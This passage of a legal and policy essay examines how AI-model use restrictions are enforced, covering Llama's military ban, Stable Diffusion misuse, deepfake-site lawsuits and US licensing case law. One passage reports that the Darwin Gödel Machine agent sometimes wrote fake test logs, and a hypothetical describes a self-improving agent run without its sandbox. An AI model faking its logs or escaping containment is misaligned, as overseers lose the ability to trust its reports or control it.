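Even if a use restriction stays attached to every copy, the licensor still has to enforce it by noticing a forbidden use, identifying the user, stopping the use and, if necessary, suing. Two popular AI models show how hard this can be. Researchers linked to China's military published a paper about a tool they had built on Llama, a family of language models that Meta lets people download. Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, has been available for anyone to run at home since 2022, and at least some people have used it for things its license forbids.

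### A Chinese military tool built on Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 1, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on military dialogue to create ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They planned to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

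It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers reported that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured performance or whether anyone had put the tool into service. They used only 100,000 dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean".

The tool's quality doesn't affect whether they broke the license. Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and an intelligence tool for an army is a clear breach.

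Meta could learn of the breach only because the researchers had published it. Pomfret and Pang found a second paper, in which two researchers at a Chinese aviation company that the United States has linked to the PLA also disclosed a forbidden use of Llama 2, to train electronic-warfare strategies. A laboratory that kept such work secret would probably have escaped notice. Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless someone publishes them or sends them to Meta.

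The users were easy to identify because their names and institutions were on the paper. Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and the company said it took measures to prevent misuse. But Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms because the models were public. They mentioned no lawsuit, and Meta does not appear to have filed one since.

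Ending the researchers' license would have achieved little. The Llama 3 license lets Meta terminate it after any breach and requires the user to delete the model, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But Meta cannot check whether a military laboratory in China has deleted its files. If Meta had sued in China, it would have been asking a court there to rule against the country's own army, like the developer in Stallman's example who sues a state over torture. An American court could have ruled for Meta, but Meta would then have had to enforce the judgment in China.

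The result can be different when the user has something public to take down. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes a software project that published modified Llama models and removed them from its repositories after Meta emailed it a legal notice, so Meta did not need to go to court.

### Meta's exceptions for allied governments

In the same month as the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Another partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which seems very similar to what the PLA researchers wanted from ChatBIT.

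Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did, and that countries using AI for national security should follow international law. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Meta gave similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta announced a further extension of access in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

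The PLA remained unauthorized, but the new policy made it no easier to stop. In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the military ban as a challenge.

The exceptions do suggest that the ban affected organizations that read licenses. Defense contractors have lawyers who would want written permission, just as IBM's lawyer wanted it from Douglas Crockford. In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers, companies and government agencies to email a request if the license forbids what they want to do, and promises to consider each case. For users like these, the ban works as a requirement to ask first. A clause on self-improving agents could work the same way, and a university with an unusual but safe experiment could request an exception instead of abandoning it.

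The drawback is that the licensor decides who gets an exception. Meta judged that allied militaries were responsible users and that the PLA was not. Many people would agree, but a developer in another country could make the opposite judgment and apply it through the same kind of clause.

### Stable Diffusion on private computers

Stable Diffusion's developers, including the research group CompVis, released the model in August 2022 under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). The license has eleven use restrictions, two fewer than the BigScience license it was adapted from. Among other things, they forbid exploiting or harming minors, harassing people, spreading personal information that could harm someone, and breaking any law.

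Stable Diffusion's license, like BigScience's, lets the licensor remotely restrict uses that the license forbids. The licensor may also update the model electronically and change its output through those updates, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

These powers depend on a connection to the user's computer, which may not exist. According to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), the model could run on most recent consumer hardware from the day of its release. Anyone with the files can disconnect their computer from the internet and keep generating images. A person who wants to misuse the model also has good reason to refuse an update that would prevent it.

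The duty to update also annoyed law-abiding users. Some developers objected that it could force them to adopt every new version, even a worse one. The RAIL Initiative explains that the drafters intended the duty for critical failures, where an old version might cause unforeseen harm. A later version of the license, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the duty.

Misuse of a private copy can come to light when the user shares the results. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man who had allegedly used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual abuse images of children. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, investigators learned of him because Instagram had reported his account for distributing such images. Stable Diffusion's licensor could see neither his prompts nor the images they produced. In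 a legal brief quoted by the AI Incident Database, a Justice Department official warned that new safeguards would not stop savvy offenders from "running prior versions of these tools locally from their computers without detection".

Stable Diffusion's licensor does not appear to have taken action against this man or sued any other individual for breaking the use restrictions. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues described behavioral-use clauses in general as untested in court. A license claim would have added little in this case, since the defendant already faced possibly decades in prison.

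Even criminal law has limits inside the home. ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026), a bar association's case summary, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in August 2026. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that the US Constitution protects possession of such images at home if they don't depict a particular child. The appeal concerned only possession, not the charges of producing and distributing the images or sending them to a minor.

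A private license can in principle cover this gap, because it can forbid things that a government may not punish. But the gap concerns what people keep at home, where a licensor is least able to find a breach.

### San Francisco's suit against image websites

Public authorities have had more success against businesses that offer forbidden uses to the public. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. In *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), his office blames the availability of open-source AI models, which people had trained further on pornography and abuse images, but doesn't name any model.

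Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the case began when two of his lawyers read an article about teenage girls who had become victims. His office then had to find out who ran the sites. Fortune (2024) reported that the operators were based in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere. Only one of the original defendants was in the United States, according to the Daily Journal's *SF City Attorney files lawsuit against deepfake nude image generators* (2024).

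By March 2025, the city had identified several of the sites' hidden owners, partly by contacting companies whose search or payment services the sites relied on, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Some domain registrars also helped take the sites down.

In mid-2025 one company, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never again run a website that makes such images. By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected to win by default against at least three others and was still trying to serve one more. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California. This is slow progress for eighteen months of litigation by a large city, but no licensor seems to have achieved as much against the same kind of use.

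The city could also rely on laws against fake pornography, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices, which would have made a site built on an Apache-licensed model just as illegal. The city did not have to own the copyright in a model, show which model each site used, or prove that the operators had accepted a license.

In July 2026, San Francisco also put pressure on app stores by sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. In September, New York prosecutors seized the domains of 12 websites that had made sexual images of about 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026).

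All of these businesses needed customers, so they needed a web address or an app store listing, and usually a way to take payment. Someone who runs the same model at home needs none of these. Chiu said that even the victims could rarely sue, because it was almost impossible to tell which website had made an image.

### What a company can do when it hosts the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers has much more control because every request passes through its computers. It can search for forbidden uses and close the accounts responsible. Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy of Llama, but the terms of its hosted Llama service let it keep content that its systems flag as a possible violation, according to ConductAtlas.

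| Step | Licensor of a downloaded model | Company that hosts its model | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the use | Needs a publication or a report | Can monitor requests directly | Needs victims, journalists or platforms to report it |
| Identify the user | Needs the user to have given a name | Has account details, which may be false | Can seek records from other companies |
| Stop the use | Can ask the user, or a site that hosts copies | Can close the account | Can seek a court order or seize a domain |
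| Sue | For infringement or breach of contract | For breach of contract | Only if the use breaks a law |

Hosting a model does not guarantee that users will follow its terms. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, yet in 2026 the company accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that extract the abilities of American models this way.

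If Anthropic is right, someone collected a useful amount of training data through a service whose provider could see every request. This is plausible because a question asked to train a rival model can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer. The provider may have to find a pattern across many accounts, and the user can open new accounts when old ones are closed. Closing an account also doesn't remove the answers the user has already saved, and the provider has little more control over those than a licensor has over a downloaded model.

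Not everyone agrees that providers should restrict distillation. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had already relaxed its own rules by then. According to its FAQ, users of Llama 2 and Llama 3 were not allowed to train other models on Llama's answers, but users of Llama 3.1 and later versions are, as long as they credit Llama.

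Meta now releases some models and keeps others to itself. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, under what Chan describes as a "permissive" license. Two months later it released Muse Spark Open for download but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Keeping a model on its own servers gives Meta more control over how it is used than Llama's military ban did.

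### A self-improving agent at home

Suppose a hobbyist downloads a self-improving agent whose license includes the illustrative clause requiring a sandbox. The hobbyist pairs it with a downloaded language model, removes the sandbox and lets the agent rewrite itself for a week.

The licensor of a self-improving agent would probably never notice a breach. The PLA researchers published a paper, the Wisconsin defendant allegedly sent images through Instagram, and the image websites advertised to the public. But a self-improving agent mainly produces a better version of itself, which its owner can keep and use privately. Other people might learn of the breach only if the agent attacked someone else's computer, and by then the clause would have failed to prevent the attack.

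Using a hosted model would be of limited help in detecting breaches. The provider would see the agent asking for changes to its own code, but a careful university running the agent in a sandbox would send the same requests. The provider sees the text that reaches its servers, not the setup of the computer that sent it. It might notice if the agent discussed breaking into another machine, but it couldn't routinely check that users had kept the agent in its container.

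Identifying the hobbyist would also be difficult. The licensor could require people to log in and accept the license before downloading, as BigCode does with StarCoder. The resulting list of licensees wouldn't show which of them had removed the sandbox, and it would omit anyone who got a copy from a friend. After an attack, the police might trace the hobbyist through an internet provider's records. The licensor would then learn the name from an investigation that didn't depend on the license.

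If the licensor did find the hobbyist in time, it could write and ask them to stop. They might well agree, especially if they hadn't read the license. But they could also put the sandbox back long enough to send a screenshot, then remove the sandbox again the next day.

A lawsuit would depend on evidence from the hobbyist's own computer. The hobbyist could delete the records, and the agent might have made them unreliable, since the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote fake test logs. The licensor would also have to decide whether suing a private individual was worth the cost.

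Public authorities couldn't easily take over enforcement the way San Francisco did with the image websites. Running an agent without a sandbox is not usually illegal, so they would have no law to enforce until the agent did something illegal, such as breaking into a computer. The license restricts something the law usually doesn't, but the licensor has to enforce that restriction alone.

BigScience argues that use restrictions deter people even when nobody actively enforces them, because a licensor always *could* act. It also acknowledges that the restrictions may not be enough for models anyone can download. How much they deter depends on the chance that a licensor gets through every step:

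chance of a successful lawsuit = chance of noticing × chance of identifying the user × chance of suing and winning

Suppose a licensor notices 1% of breaches at home, identifies half of those users, and sues and wins against half of the ones it identifies. Only one breach in 400 would lead to a successful lawsuit. Suing and winning against every identified user would raise that to only one in 200, while noticing 10% of breaches would raise it to one in 40, even with the original chance of winning. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better legal drafting does little about breaches that nobody sees.

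A use-restricted license is much more likely to restrain a company or university than a user the licensor cannot reach. Employees may report a breach, the organization has a public address and a reputation to protect, and its lawyers may forbid the experiment before anyone complains.

A developer who needs to control every run could host the agent instead of publishing it. The sandbox would then run on the developer's own machines, where users couldn't remove it. But other researchers could no longer download, study or modify the scaffold, and letting them do so is the reason for releasing it under a public license.

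## Jacobsen v. Katzer and later cases: what courts have enforced

A licensor who finds someone breaking a use restriction still has to persuade a court to act. American courts have enforced public licenses several times, usually over terms about crediting authors or sharing source code. The most important of these cases, Jacobsen v. Katzer, was about model train software. None of the leading cases involved a list of forbidden uses for AI, so lawyers have to predict from them how a judge would treat one.

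### The model-train software

Robert Jacobsen managed a group of programmers who wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control model trains. They released it under the Artistic License, an open-source license. According to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Matthew Katzer's competing company used some of DecoderPro's files in its commercial product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the license, the source of the files, and any description of its changes.

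Katzer's company admitted that it had copied the files but argued that the license allowed this. The trial judge called the license "intentionally broad" and held that leaving out the credits was at most a breach of contract. The distinction between breach and infringement mattered because Jacobsen wanted an injunction, a court order to stop. An injunction requires irreparable harm, which courts in that region presumed in cases of copyright infringement but not breach of contract.

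The appeals judges disagreed. A copyright owner who licenses a work normally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement, but can still sue if the licensee exceeds the license's limits. A term that sets such a limit is a condition, and any other promise in the license is a covenant. The Artistic License called its copying terms "conditions" and granted permission "provided that" users followed them. Under California law, "provided that" usually creates a condition. Anyone who copied the work without following the attribution terms therefore did so without permission, which is infringement.

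Katzer's company also argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the software away. The Federal Circuit replied that the credits led users back to the project's website, where some might become contributors. It added that, because damages would be so speculative, the license terms might be meaningless without an injunction.

In January 2009, after the case went back to the trial court, the judge refused to grant an injunction because Jacobsen had offered no evidence of actual harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

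Developers can take a simple drafting lesson from the decision, but its economic reasoning suits a safety clause less well. Credits help the author of the software, while a rule that an agent must run in a sandbox mainly helps strangers whose computers the agent might otherwise damage.

### The game bot

The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) is much less helpful to licensors. Blizzard publishes the online game World of Warcraft, and its terms of use forbade bots. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the early levels while the player did something else, and had earned $3.5 million from about 120,000 licenses by September 2008.

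Blizzard argued that a computer copies the game into memory whenever someone plays, that this copy was unauthorized if the player had broken the terms by using a bot, and that MDY was liable for encouraging the infringement. The trial judge agreed, and MDY faced a $6.5 million judgment for this and Blizzard's other claims.

The appeals judges rejected the infringement claim because they read the ban on bots as a covenant. Nothing in that section made the player's permission depend on obeying the ban, and the section's title, "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", was not enough to do so. Delaware law governed the terms, and Delaware courts prefer to read ambiguous terms as covenants.

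The judges also held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if there is a "nexus", or connection, between the term and one of the owner's exclusive rights. They borrowed an earlier case's example of a license that allows someone to make one copy of a book but not to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only breach the contract, because copyright gives the owner no exclusive right over reading.

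The Ninth Circuit held that copying a program into memory did not provide the required connection between the license violation and copyright. Every program copies itself into memory when it runs, so the court warned that a software company could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into infringement. Most behavioral-use clauses have this problem because someone who uses a program to set insurance premiums or watch a crowd may be copying it only into memory. The licensor could still sue for breach of contract. The ruling binds federal courts in California and other western states, but appeals courts elsewhere may disagree.

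The judges did uphold MDY's liability under a separate law against selling tools that bypass access controls. Blizzard had built a program called Warden to keep bots off its servers, and MDY had changed Glider to avoid detection. The claim succeeded because playing the game required a connection to Blizzard's servers. The trial judge had rejected the same claim for the code on players' own disks, which they could read without encountering Warden. A downloaded agent is like the code on those disks, so this law would probably not help its developer.

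### Applying the two tests to self-improvement

The illustrative clause on self-modification requires that the agent run in a sandbox, under limits it cannot change, and that a human review a new version before it leaves the sandbox. The clause begins "You may not use the Software" and, if added to the RAIL source code template, would follow an unconditional grant of rights, so a judge following *MDY* would probably call it a covenant.

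The developer could fix this by moving the requirement into the grant, so that users may copy and modify the software "provided that" they meet it. StarCoder's license and the ccBT license tie permission to compliance in a similar way.

A clause on self-improvement is easier to tie to an exclusive right than a ban on surveillance, because each rewrite copies and adapts the scaffold. In a close parallel, the Ninth Circuit explained that a player who broke the ban on derivative works in Blizzard's terms would infringe copyright, while a player who harassed others with messages would only breach the contract.

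Not every breach of the clause involves copying or adaptation, though:

| What the user does | Effect on the licensed code | Likely claim if the term is a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent create new versions without a sandbox | Copies and adapts it | Infringement, though the user could dispute the connection |
| Lets an unchanged version exceed its time limit | Runs it | Breach of contract |
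| Moves an unreviewed version to another computer | Copies it | Probably infringement |
| Publishes an evolved agent without the restrictions | Copies and distributes it | Infringement |
| Uses the agent for surveillance | Runs it | Breach of contract |

A defendant would say that the license already allows modification and that the developer objects only to the computer's network settings. On this view, the clause is the kind of rule about disfavored conduct that worried the judges in *MDY*. The developer could reply that Katzer's company also had permission to modify and distribute the files, and that Jacobsen objected only to how it did so.

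The developer's reply is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect because Jacobsen's terms applied to the modified files themselves, which had to carry credits and a record of changes. A sandbox is part of the environment in which someone modifies the code. A condition that allows new versions only inside a sandbox is still fairly closely related to modification, but a cap on the agent's spending is much less so. The clause is therefore more likely to count as a license condition than a ban on surveillance is, though a judge could still treat parts of it as contract terms.

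Another limit comes from Oracle's long dispute with Rimini Street, a company that services Oracle's software. According to Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing*, the Ninth Circuit held that a program is a derivative work only if it copies or incorporates some part of the other program. Working with that program, even exclusively, isn't enough. An agent that writes a new tool in a separate file without changing its scaffold may therefore not be making a derivative work. This limit would matter little for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which copies a whole agent each time it makes a new version.

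### Modifying code without the owner's permission

Under Section 117 of the US copyright statute, someone who owns a copy of a program doesn't need a license to copy or adapt it if doing so is an essential step in using the program with a machine. A person can own a copy of a program without owning its copyright, just as someone who buys a novel owns the book while the author keeps the copyright.

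Blizzard's players couldn't rely on section 117 because they were only licensees of their copies. The Ninth Circuit treats users as licensees if the copyright owner says it is granting a license, significantly restricts transfers, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Blizzard did all three. For example, a player transferring the game had to delete every copy and find a recipient who accepted the terms.

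An OpenRAIL meets the parts of this test about granting a license and restricting use. But it is "open" in that people can give away as many copies as they like, provided they pass on the restrictions. A user could argue that this condition isn't a significant limit on transfers and that they own their copy, which could weaken the developer's infringement claim. A plain RAIL that forbids redistribution would be safer on this point.

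In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the federal appeals court in New York held that a company could modify programs whose copies it owned, including by adding features, without the author's permission. A hobbyist who owned a copy of a self-improving agent could argue that rewriting the code is an essential step in using it, because the agent is supposed to work by rewriting itself. If a judge agreed, running the loop at home without a sandbox would not infringe the copyright. Under Section 117, the hobbyist would still need the copyright owner's permission to give the adapted version to anyone else.

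Fair use is a less predictable defense. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. None of these factors concerns whether an experiment was safe. A researcher who experiments with free code takes no sales from its author, but copies the whole program and uses it for the purpose its author intended, which weighs against fair use.

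Recent AI rulings offer limited guidance. In 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research startup that had claimed fair use, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed it was not a generative AI case. The case also concerned training a product on someone else's material, not running an agent that its developer had offered to the public.

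### When AI wrote the code

A developer can sue for infringement only if copyright protects the code, and US copyright requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., confirmed the human author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which concerned a picture that the applicant said his AI system had made alone. That January, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of the output, but that people can own the copyright in their own selection, arrangement or changes.

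License conditions that rely on copyright could be seriously weakened for new scaffolds, because AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies. If a developer asks a coding agent for a self-improving system and publishes the result with few changes, the developer may own the copyright in little beyond the structure and the parts written by hand. Someone who copies only the rest needs no permission, so the license's conditions have no effect under copyright law. A contract might still bind them if they agreed to it.

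Self-modification worsens this weakness over time. The agent's new lines probably have no human author, so neither the original developer nor the person running the agent owns them. The developer keeps a claim only over the human-written code that survives.

The agent may also delete copyright notices as it edits. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts the removal of such notices, and programmers sued OpenAI and Microsoft under it over code from GitHub. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their case in September 2026 (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). Mullin (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling as a refusal to broaden a narrow law.

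*Nothing to Remove* (Fenwick) summarizes the holding as saying that Copilot, the coding assistant in the case, creates new code and not "stripped copies". An agent that edits a licensed file and deletes the notice at the top seems closer to making a stripped copy. But section 1202 also requires knowledge or intent, and the person running the agent might not know that the notice was deleted.

### Suing for breach of contract

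A contract claim does not require a connection to an exclusive right, so it can cover bans on surveillance as well as self-modification. *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017) showed that a public license can support such a claim. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, under the GPL or a paid license. It alleged that Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, had put Ghostscript in its products without paying or releasing its source code.

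Hancom argued that it had never signed anything. A federal judge in California let the contract claim proceed because Hancom had allegedly used the program without a paid license while publicly saying that its use was under the GPL. The judge also rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced the claim, since the GPL's duty to share source code goes beyond what copyright requires. A promise to use a sandbox also goes beyond what copyright requires. The companies settled later that year, before a final judgment on the contract.

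A license is harder to enforce against a user who never saw it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the appeals court in New York refused to bind people who had downloaded free software when the license terms were further down the page than the download button. StarCoder's login form avoids this problem by requiring users to tick a box. A developer who only puts a license file in a GitHub repository has much weaker evidence that anyone agreed to the license.

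Copyright applies whether or not a person accepts the license. Someone who never accepted it also never received its permission, so copying the code may infringe copyright unless section 117, fair use or another permission applies. A Munich court used similar reasoning in 2004 in a case that Harald Welte, a developer of Linux networking software, brought against the router company Sitecom. The company had distributed his software without the source code or the text of the GPL. The court upheld an injunction and explained that if the GPL's terms were invalid, Sitecom would have no right to distribute the software.

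That argument worked well against a company selling routers, because distribution clearly needs the copyright owner's permission. It would be weaker against someone who downloads an agent from its official page and runs it privately. A judge might find that publishing the code implied permission, since the developer plainly meant people to download and run it. Someone who relied on a mirror that wrongly labeled the code "MIT" could also ask the court to reduce the damages because the mistake was innocent.

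### When an agent downloads the code

An AI agent might download a licensed scaffold and copy parts of it into itself before any person reads the terms. Since the agent can't be a licensee, the scaffold's developer would have to sue the person or company operating the agent.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no person reviewed what they did. If an agent ticked StarCoder's acceptance box, the agent's operator might be bound by the license. If the agent only copied files from a public repository, there might be no acceptance, just as there might be none if a person copied them.

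A case about an AI shopping agent offers an analogy for deciding who is responsible. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction Amazon had obtained against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. According to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026), the judges held that the *user* was accessing Amazon's computers, because the agent worked through the user's browser and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

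By analogy, the person who runs a self-improving agent would be responsible for its downloads, and the company that made the agent would not. But the judges were interpreting anti-hacking laws and limited their decision to the facts before them. The result could differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that later that month Amazon asked the full court to reconsider.

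To prove copyright infringement, the developer would not have to show that the operator knew about the license. The operator could still argue that the agent's choice to copy this code was not the operator's own act. That argument would be weak if the operator had told the agent to copy a particular repository, but stronger if the operator had given only a general instruction to "improve yourself."

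### Can anyone besides the licensor sue?

Individual developers often can't afford a lawsuit, so it would help if other people could enforce their licenses. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, has been trying to establish that television buyers can. It bought a Vizio set in 2018, found software under the GPL in it, and sued for the source code in 2021 as a customer rather than a copyright holder.

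Vizio tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that the GPL is only a copyright license. A federal judge rejected this argument and returned the case to California's courts in May 2022, as LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports. SFC was suing as a third-party beneficiary, someone who may enforce a contract that others made partly for that person's benefit. The state judge later held that copyright law did not displace SFC's contract claim, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

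The Conservancy lost on a narrower point in December 2025, when the judge ruled that version 2 of the GPL doesn't require Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software on their sets. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* notes that the Conservancy denied ever arguing that devices must keep working after modification. In February 2026, the judge left the main question, whether a customer can demand the source code, for a jury. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the trial was scheduled to start on August 10, 2026.

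A win for the Conservancy would help people who enforce RAILs, but perhaps not by much, because a television buyer receives the software and needs the source code to change it, while a hospital whose network might be attacked by someone's agent has received nothing and may never have heard of the license. A developer could help the hospital by stating in the license that people endangered by a breach may enforce it. But that would also expose ordinary users to claims from a very large number of strangers, so many companies would refuse the software.

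The Conservancy also argues that a menu on Vizio's televisions offered the source code on request and that one of the Conservancy's employees accepted the offer. This argument doesn't depend on who the GPL's beneficiaries are. Baker Botts reports that the judge found factual disputes about when this happened and who made the request. A company that advertises its agents as always running in a sandbox might likewise be making a promise that its customers could enforce, whatever the license said.

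### Can a user delete the restriction?

A developer might add a clause on self-improvement to an existing copyleft license. The database company Neo4j tried something similar with a commercial restriction. It had offered its enterprise database under the AGPL, but in May 2018 it switched to a license that combined the AGPL's terms with the Commons Clause (Northern District of California, 2021). The Commons Clause barred people who hadn't paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services.

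John Mark Suhy, who runs the consulting company PureThink, relied on the AGPL's right to remove added restrictions and treated the software as ordinary AGPL code without the Commons Clause. The trial judge disagreed. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes his reasoning that the AGPL forbids licensees from adding restrictions but doesn't stop the copyright owner from doing so.

The Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against Suhy in 2022, but this was a limited endorsement. The Software Freedom Conservancy explains that appeals courts defer heavily to trial judges on such injunctions, and that this one controlled what Suhy could do and say while the case continued. The decision was unpublished, so later courts need not follow it. Mitchell (2022) thought the interesting part of the dispute was the trial judge's refusal to let users remove the Commons Clause.

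Suhy's side appealed again, and this time the right to remove restrictions was a central issue. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) argues that users may delete restrictions even when the original licensor added them. The Free Software Foundation (2025), which wrote the AGPL, also filed a brief to correct what it called misstatements about itself and the license.

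Unless the Ninth Circuit rules otherwise, a developer who wrote an entire scaffold has some legal support for adding a sandbox clause to the AGPL. That support doesn't extend to AGPL code other people wrote. The developer could avoid the dispute by licensing the scaffold under OpenRAIL-S and leaving out copyleft code.

### Vagueness, harm and remedies

Kate Downing, a lawyer who works on open-source licensing, stated her view in the title of a 2023 essay, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. Vague terms are one reason to share her doubts. A judge can't enforce a promise without knowing what it requires, and courts often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it. Under *MDY*, unclear wording about whether a term is a condition can also leave the licensor with a contract claim instead of an infringement claim.

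The RAIL Initiative takes a less legalistic view of enforcement. Its FAQ describes a license as the licensor's statement telling potential users how they should use the work, and adds that outsiders can report a model's misuse to its licensor or hosting platform. This may be enough for a careless user, but it doesn't answer the objection that a determined user may ignore a statement nobody can enforce.

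A court can decide fairly easily whether an agent could reach the internet, so a licensor enforcing a sandbox clause would have more trouble showing harm than showing that the clause is clear. Contract damages usually cover the licensor's actual loss. If a hobbyist runs a free agent without a sandbox and nothing goes wrong, the licensor has lost nothing. Even if the agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital bears most of the loss. In *Jacobsen*, both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages under a contract theory.

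Artifex avoided this problem because it also sold commercial licenses for Ghostscript, and the judge allowed their price to serve as a measure of damages. A developer who charged $50,000 for permission to run an agent without a sandbox could use that price in the same way, but selling exemptions would make the sandbox requirement look less like a safety rule. The license could instead set a sum payable for each breach, although US courts won't enforce such a sum if it works as a penalty.

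The condition matters because copyright offers stronger remedies than contract law. The Ninth Circuit lists statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, seizure of infringing copies and payment of the owner's legal fees. Statutory damages don't require proof of actual loss, but both they and legal fees are normally available only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began or within a short grace period after publication. A developer who uploads a scaffold to GitHub and never registers it would probably have to prove a loss or show that the user had profited to recover damages.

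An injunction would suit a safety clause best, because it could stop a dangerous run before anyone was hurt. But the Ninth Circuit dropped its presumption of irreparable harm in copyright cases in 2011, so the developer would need evidence of such harm to itself. Judges also consider the public interest, including danger to strangers, but that danger can't replace harm to the person suing. In a contract case, a judge can order someone to keep a promise, which Baker Botts mentions as a possible remedy against Vizio. Ordering Vizio to hand over source code is simple enough, but if a judge ordered a user to keep an agent in a sandbox, someone would have to keep checking that the user complied.

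### A suit that would test the question

Behavioral-use clauses were still untested in court in 2025, according to McDuff and colleagues. The lack of rulings is weak evidence that the clauses are invalid, because licensors may not have noticed breaches, may have decided that suing would cost too much, or may have resolved disputes with a letter. A licensor also cannot claim that the clauses must be valid because nobody has challenged them, since people who ignore a restriction unnoticed have no reason to challenge it in court.

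Open-source licenses also took a long time to reach court. The Free Software Foundation published the first GPL in 1989, and the Munich ruling, widely regarded as the first to enforce the GPL, came fifteen years later. The RAIL Initiative has promoted its licenses only since 2019, and far fewer projects use them.

A useful test case would need a developer who had written most of a scaffold by hand, registered the copyright, and required users to accept the license before downloading. The license would permit users to create new versions only on the condition that they use a sandbox. The defendant should be an identifiable company that had published logs of its agent rewriting itself with open internet access, so that the parties could argue about the law and not the facts. If the company had also used the agent for surveillance that the license forbids, the developer could include both breaches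 in one suit.

A federal judge in California would have to apply *MDY* to each breach. If the judge ruled that the rewriting infringed copyright but the surveillance only broke a contract, that would confirm that clauses on self-modification have a legal advantage. The company would probably raise section 117 and fair use, and perhaps copyright misuse, a defense against owners who stretch their copyright too far. The Ninth Circuit did not need to decide the misuse defense in *MDY*. The ruling on the developer's request for an injunction would show whether a judge accepts danger to other people as one reason to stop an experiment.

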